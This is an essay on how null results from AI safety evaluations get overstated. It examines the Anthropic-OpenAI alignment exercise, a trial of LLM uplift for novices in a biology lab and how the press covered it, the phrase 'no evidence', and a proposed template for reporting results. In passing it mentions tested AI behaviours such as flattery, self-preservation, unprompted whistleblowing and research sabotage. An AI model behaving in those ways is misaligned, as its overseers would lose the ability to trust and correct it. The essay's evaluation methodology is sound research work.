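To judge a null result, a reader needs to know how many trials were run, under what conditions, and how likely the test was to find the behaviour if it existed. A technical report may spread this information over dozens of pages, while a summary has room for a sentence or two. Writers usually keep the statement that the test did not find the behaviour and drop the rest. Small changes of wording can then turn that statement into a claim the test never supported.

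### From "did not observe" to "was not"

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattery, helping with misuse and acting to preserve themselves. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. Some of its sentences describe only what the researchers saw. For example, all the models occasionally reported serious wrongdoing to outsiders, but the researchers "did not observe whistleblowing in response to early hints of wrongdoing". But the main findings begin with "No model we tested was egregiously misaligned", which is a claim about the models themselves.

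The main finding also appears without a number of trials. The caption of a chart on misuse mentions about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, but it is unclear whether these are totals for each model. If each model had 1,250 independent conversations and a behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.24%. But the conversations came from 250 starting prompts, and counting each prompt as one trial raises the bound to 1.2%. Both bounds would apply only to a behaviour that a scorer can mark as present or absent, whereas "egregiously misaligned" is an overall judgement.

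That judgement may well be right. Bowman and colleagues note that the models had been in public use for some time, which makes major surprises less likely. They also acknowledge the limits of their tests: the conversations were simulated, they could not use evaluations that depend on a model's private reasoning, and they consider the absolute scores meaningless. But a reader who remembers only the first sentence of the findings knows none of this. "We saw no egregious misalignment in our tests" would have limited the claim to what they tested, and it is only one word longer.

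AISI was more careful when it described its null result on research sabotage as encouraging initial evidence.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Following one result from the original paper to the press makes other errors easier to see. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The worry is that a model could supply the expertise a would-be bioterrorist lacks. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift".

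The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instruction. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

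The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

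The interval even includes the effect that the researchers designed the trial to detect. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.1. The interval also includes the ratio of about 2.3 from a separate survey, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) expected rates of 12% and 27%.

The trial was this imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the completion rate in the internet-only group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula for underpowered tests, a non-significant result at 36% power is only about 1.5 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. The actual counts are a little more informative. Given that nine people finished in total, a split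 of four and five is about 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds, and about six times as probable as if it triples them.

The trial does rule out some possibilities. Four of the 77 people with AI finished, so the 95% confidence interval for their completion rate extends up to about 13%. For novices like these, working under these conditions with these models, the forecast of 27% was therefore too high, and the planned 40.4% was much too high. The largest increase compatible with the counts is about seven percentage points. The ratio of the two completion rates could still be large because so few people finished without AI. But the difference in percentage points matters more for estimating how many more novices could succeed, and the trial is fairly reassuring about that difference.

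More detailed measures lean towards a benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When it became clear that few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and puts the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (The number 2.62 appears in two intervals by coincidence. One is for the whole core sequence and comes straight from the counts, and the other is the model's estimate for a single task.)

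The pooled estimates deserve less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and both intervals include the possibility of no effect. Still, few people who read only "no significant difference" would guess that, under the researchers' own model, a benefit is much more likely than not.

### How others described the trial

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published a summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It gives the completion rates, calls the intervals wide, and explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. It concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". A co-author's post for METR (2026), a group that measures what AI models can do, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 that directly addresses only one threat, a novice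 using AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Both pieces are short and easy to read, so a public summary doesn't have to overstate the result.

The most common mistake is to turn "no significant difference" into "no effect". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) correctly reports that overall success rates did not differ significantly. It then sets out to explain why the models "failed to uplift novice participants", an assumption also present in its title. The trial showed only that any help from the models was too small or too uncertain for a trial of this size to detect.

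Hong and colleagues come close to overstating their own null result. They write in their discussion that access to AI "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, but add in the same sentence that the low completion rates limit how informative this is. A journalist who quoted only the first half of the sentence would mislead readers.

The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that AI models "provided no significant uplift" in the trial. A statistician will understand this correctly, but many newspaper readers will take "significant" to mean "large" or "important". The article reports four completions in the AI group and five in the other, but gives no interval or power. It also omits that the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks.

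The article also introduces the trial as a sign that models "still have some way to go as real-world lab assistants", which generalizes from one test setting to all laboratory work. The participants were novices working on one set of tasks, and the same article reports Anthropic's finding that its models help PhD-level experts work faster and write better experimental plans, though every plan contained critical errors. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found substantial uplift.

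Readers can also read too much into a success in one setting. Nine people completed the core tasks, but they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't show any of them could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

The phrase "still have some way to go" also applies a null result from one group of models to their successors. Most of the models in the trial were available in June 2025, and the Hindustan Times itself reports that four new leading models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the results.

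Whether the null result is likely to hold for newer models depends on why the novices did so badly. A better chatbot might help a lot if they were following bad advice, but not much if they mainly lacked manual skill. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got past the planning stage of one task, the original analysis counted 56 as having planned correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

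This suggests that poor advice held some people back, although those with bad plans might have failed even with good plans. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift. They overstate the original null result but are careful not to extend it to newer models.

Selective reporting can also make a null result look positive. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* takes its headline from one of the trial's five tasks. The AI group succeeded at that task 69% of the time and the group without AI 55%, but the difference was not significant. Someone who sees only the headline could credit AI with the whole 69%. The article does mention that the trial found no significant improvement overall.

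### The phrase "no evidence"

Journalists often report null results with the phrase "no evidence". Scott Alexander argues in *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they use it for two very different situations. Sometimes it means that a claim is plausible but nobody has checked it yet, as with airborne spread of the virus early in the COVID pandemic. At other times it means that there is strong evidence against the claim, as with the claim that vaccines cause miscarriages. Readers who have seen several claims of the first kind turn out to be true have little reason to believe headlines of the second kind.

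After a null result, a question isn't completely open, because someone has checked, but they may not have looked hard enough to justify calling the claim false. A reader of the sentence "There is no evidence that this model sabotages its users' work" can't tell how thorough the search was, or whether there was one.

Alexander also argues that "no evidence" is almost never literally true. Hundreds of people say that aliens have abducted them, and eyewitness reports are evidence, even if most of us think everything else we know outweighs them. Nobody has published a study on whether Henry VIII had a spleen, but it would be silly to doubt that he had one for that reason. Alexander recommends considering how much a finding should change a belief that people already hold for other reasons.

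Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* describes an example from the day after he published the post. The Financial Times used the phrase "no evidence" for a single study that had failed to find that a COVID variant was less lethal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that the variant was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, then rose to 80%. If the study caused the entire initial fall, the forecasters treated it as evidence against the claim, with a Bayes factor of about 1.5, but not as a refutation.

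When nobody has investigated a question, Alexander suggests writing "no evidence either way". When experts believe that something is false, he suggests saying so and, ideally, explaining why. A summary of a null result can similarly describe the search. "The model refused all 520 harmful requests" is no longer than "there is no evidence that the model is harmful", and it gives the reader some idea of how thorough the search was.

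### Dismissing every null result

Kaur calls it an overcorrection to ignore null results altogether because of these errors, and draws a comparison with medicine. Regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept using trials but began to require enough statistical power to support the claims made for the drug.

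Kaur's table of claims applies the same idea to AI, listing how many independent clean trials a tester needs before making each claim, depending on how often a dangerous model would do harm. The safer model in the comparison does harm half as often.

| Claim | Dangerous model's rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
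| The result doubles the odds that the model is the safer one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result multiplies those odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result multiplies those odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 520 clean responses, a tester can make every claim in the 1% column except the last, but only the upper-bound claim in the other three columns. The largest public test set that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for every claim in the 1% column and for a doubling of the odds at 0.1%. Seven of the eight test sets have at least the 299 items needed to keep the risk of passing a dangerous model below 5% when its rate is 1%.

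By this standard, companies sometimes claim too little. Kaur considers a tenfold shift in the odds a stronger claim than any in current system cards, yet an AdvBench run with no harmful outputs supports it if a dangerous model would produce them on 1% of prompts. If that rate is 0.01%, the company can claim only that harmful outputs occur less than once in 174 similar prompts. Kaur thinks it should publish that figure rather than just report that it saw no harmful outputs.

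The table depends on someone's choice of column, and a company could choose the 1% column simply because its test is large enough to support the claims there. A claim taken from the table therefore means little unless the company states and justifies the rate it assumed. The bound in the first row needs no such assumption, but after only a few trials it is too high to be useful.

Ignoring null results would also discard useful evidence. The biology trial was underpowered and the models it tested are now old, but it showed that the forecasters had expected far too many novices to finish, with or without AI. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result, which is a reasonable response to a null result of modest strength. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab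 Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions.

### What a full report would contain

Kaur proposes a 22-entry reporting template that a company would complete for each model and type of harm before using a null result to argue that the model is safe. Some entries describe the test, including the threat it is meant to represent, what counts as a trial, and the numbers of trials and hits. Others cover the precision of the result, its strength as evidence, and how well it might carry over to other inputs. The table shows the main entries for the 520 prompts, assuming they come in families of 25 rewordings with a correlation of 0.1 within each family.

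| Entry | The 520-prompt test |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Harmful help in response to plain requests in English |
| Procedure and trial unit | Fixed list; one response to each prompt |
| Trials and hits | 520 and 0 |
| Correlation within families | 0.1 (assumed) |
| Upper bound if prompts are independent | 0.57% |
| Upper bound adjusted for families | About 1.2% |
| Hit rate on a model known to be dangerous | Not measured |
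| Hit rate on an acceptable model | Not measured |
| Strength of the result as evidence | Unknown |
| Results with reworded requests and new kinds of attack | Not tested |
| Strongest claim supported | The upper bound |

The entries without a figure are also useful, because readers can see from them that the test supports a bound on frequency but that nobody can yet calculate how strongly it favours the absence of a disposition.

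The template also includes the smallest difference the tester wanted to detect, fixed before the test. Kaur would also have companies register their harm categories, target rates and decision rules in advance. The biology trial shows why this helps. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group did significantly better at the cell culture task (79.7% against 62.5%). Because the researchers had registered a different main outcome, readers can see that this was one of many comparisons.

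Companies have rarely published even the basic numbers behind rates of harm. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one rate of harm came with exact counts of both hits and trials, and none came with the correlation needed to interpret it. The one exception may be the Claude 2 figure of four bad cases among 328 prompts.

Kaur calls this audit preliminary and describes it in only a few lines. Four of the documents are from 2023, four from 2024 and one from 2025, so the audit is weak evidence about what companies publish now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a related problem, that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. It also cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined.

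Cost may be part of the explanation, though Kaur argues that the template would cost companies little because they already hold all the data it requires. This is true of the most basic entries. A company knows how many prompts it used and how many responses it collected for each, and can calculate an upper bound in seconds. ODCV-Bench provides about this much, reporting an upper bound of 8.81% beside its result of zero.

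Other entries would take more. For instance, a company would have to run the whole test on a model known to be dangerous and compare the test's prompts with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

Companies could reasonably start with the entries that are easy to report, which are the trial unit, the number of trials, the number of hits, the conditions and an upper bound. These are enough to prevent most of the wording errors described above. The entries that take more work matter when a company wants to claim that a disposition is absent, and it is fair to expect a company that makes this claim to gather the evidence for it.

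### Rewriting an overstated sentence

Rodriguez and colleagues' statement that the models "failed to uplift novice participants" leaves out which models, how many people, what they were trying to do and how uncertain the result was. A version that says what the trial showed is longer but still fits in one sentence:

In an eight-week trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed three core laboratory tasks. This result is compatible with AI either reducing novices' chances of completing the tasks or more than doubling them.

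A headline has no room for the counts or the interval, but it can still describe what happened without implying that the effect of AI is known. One example is "Few novices completed lab tasks in trial, with or without AI".
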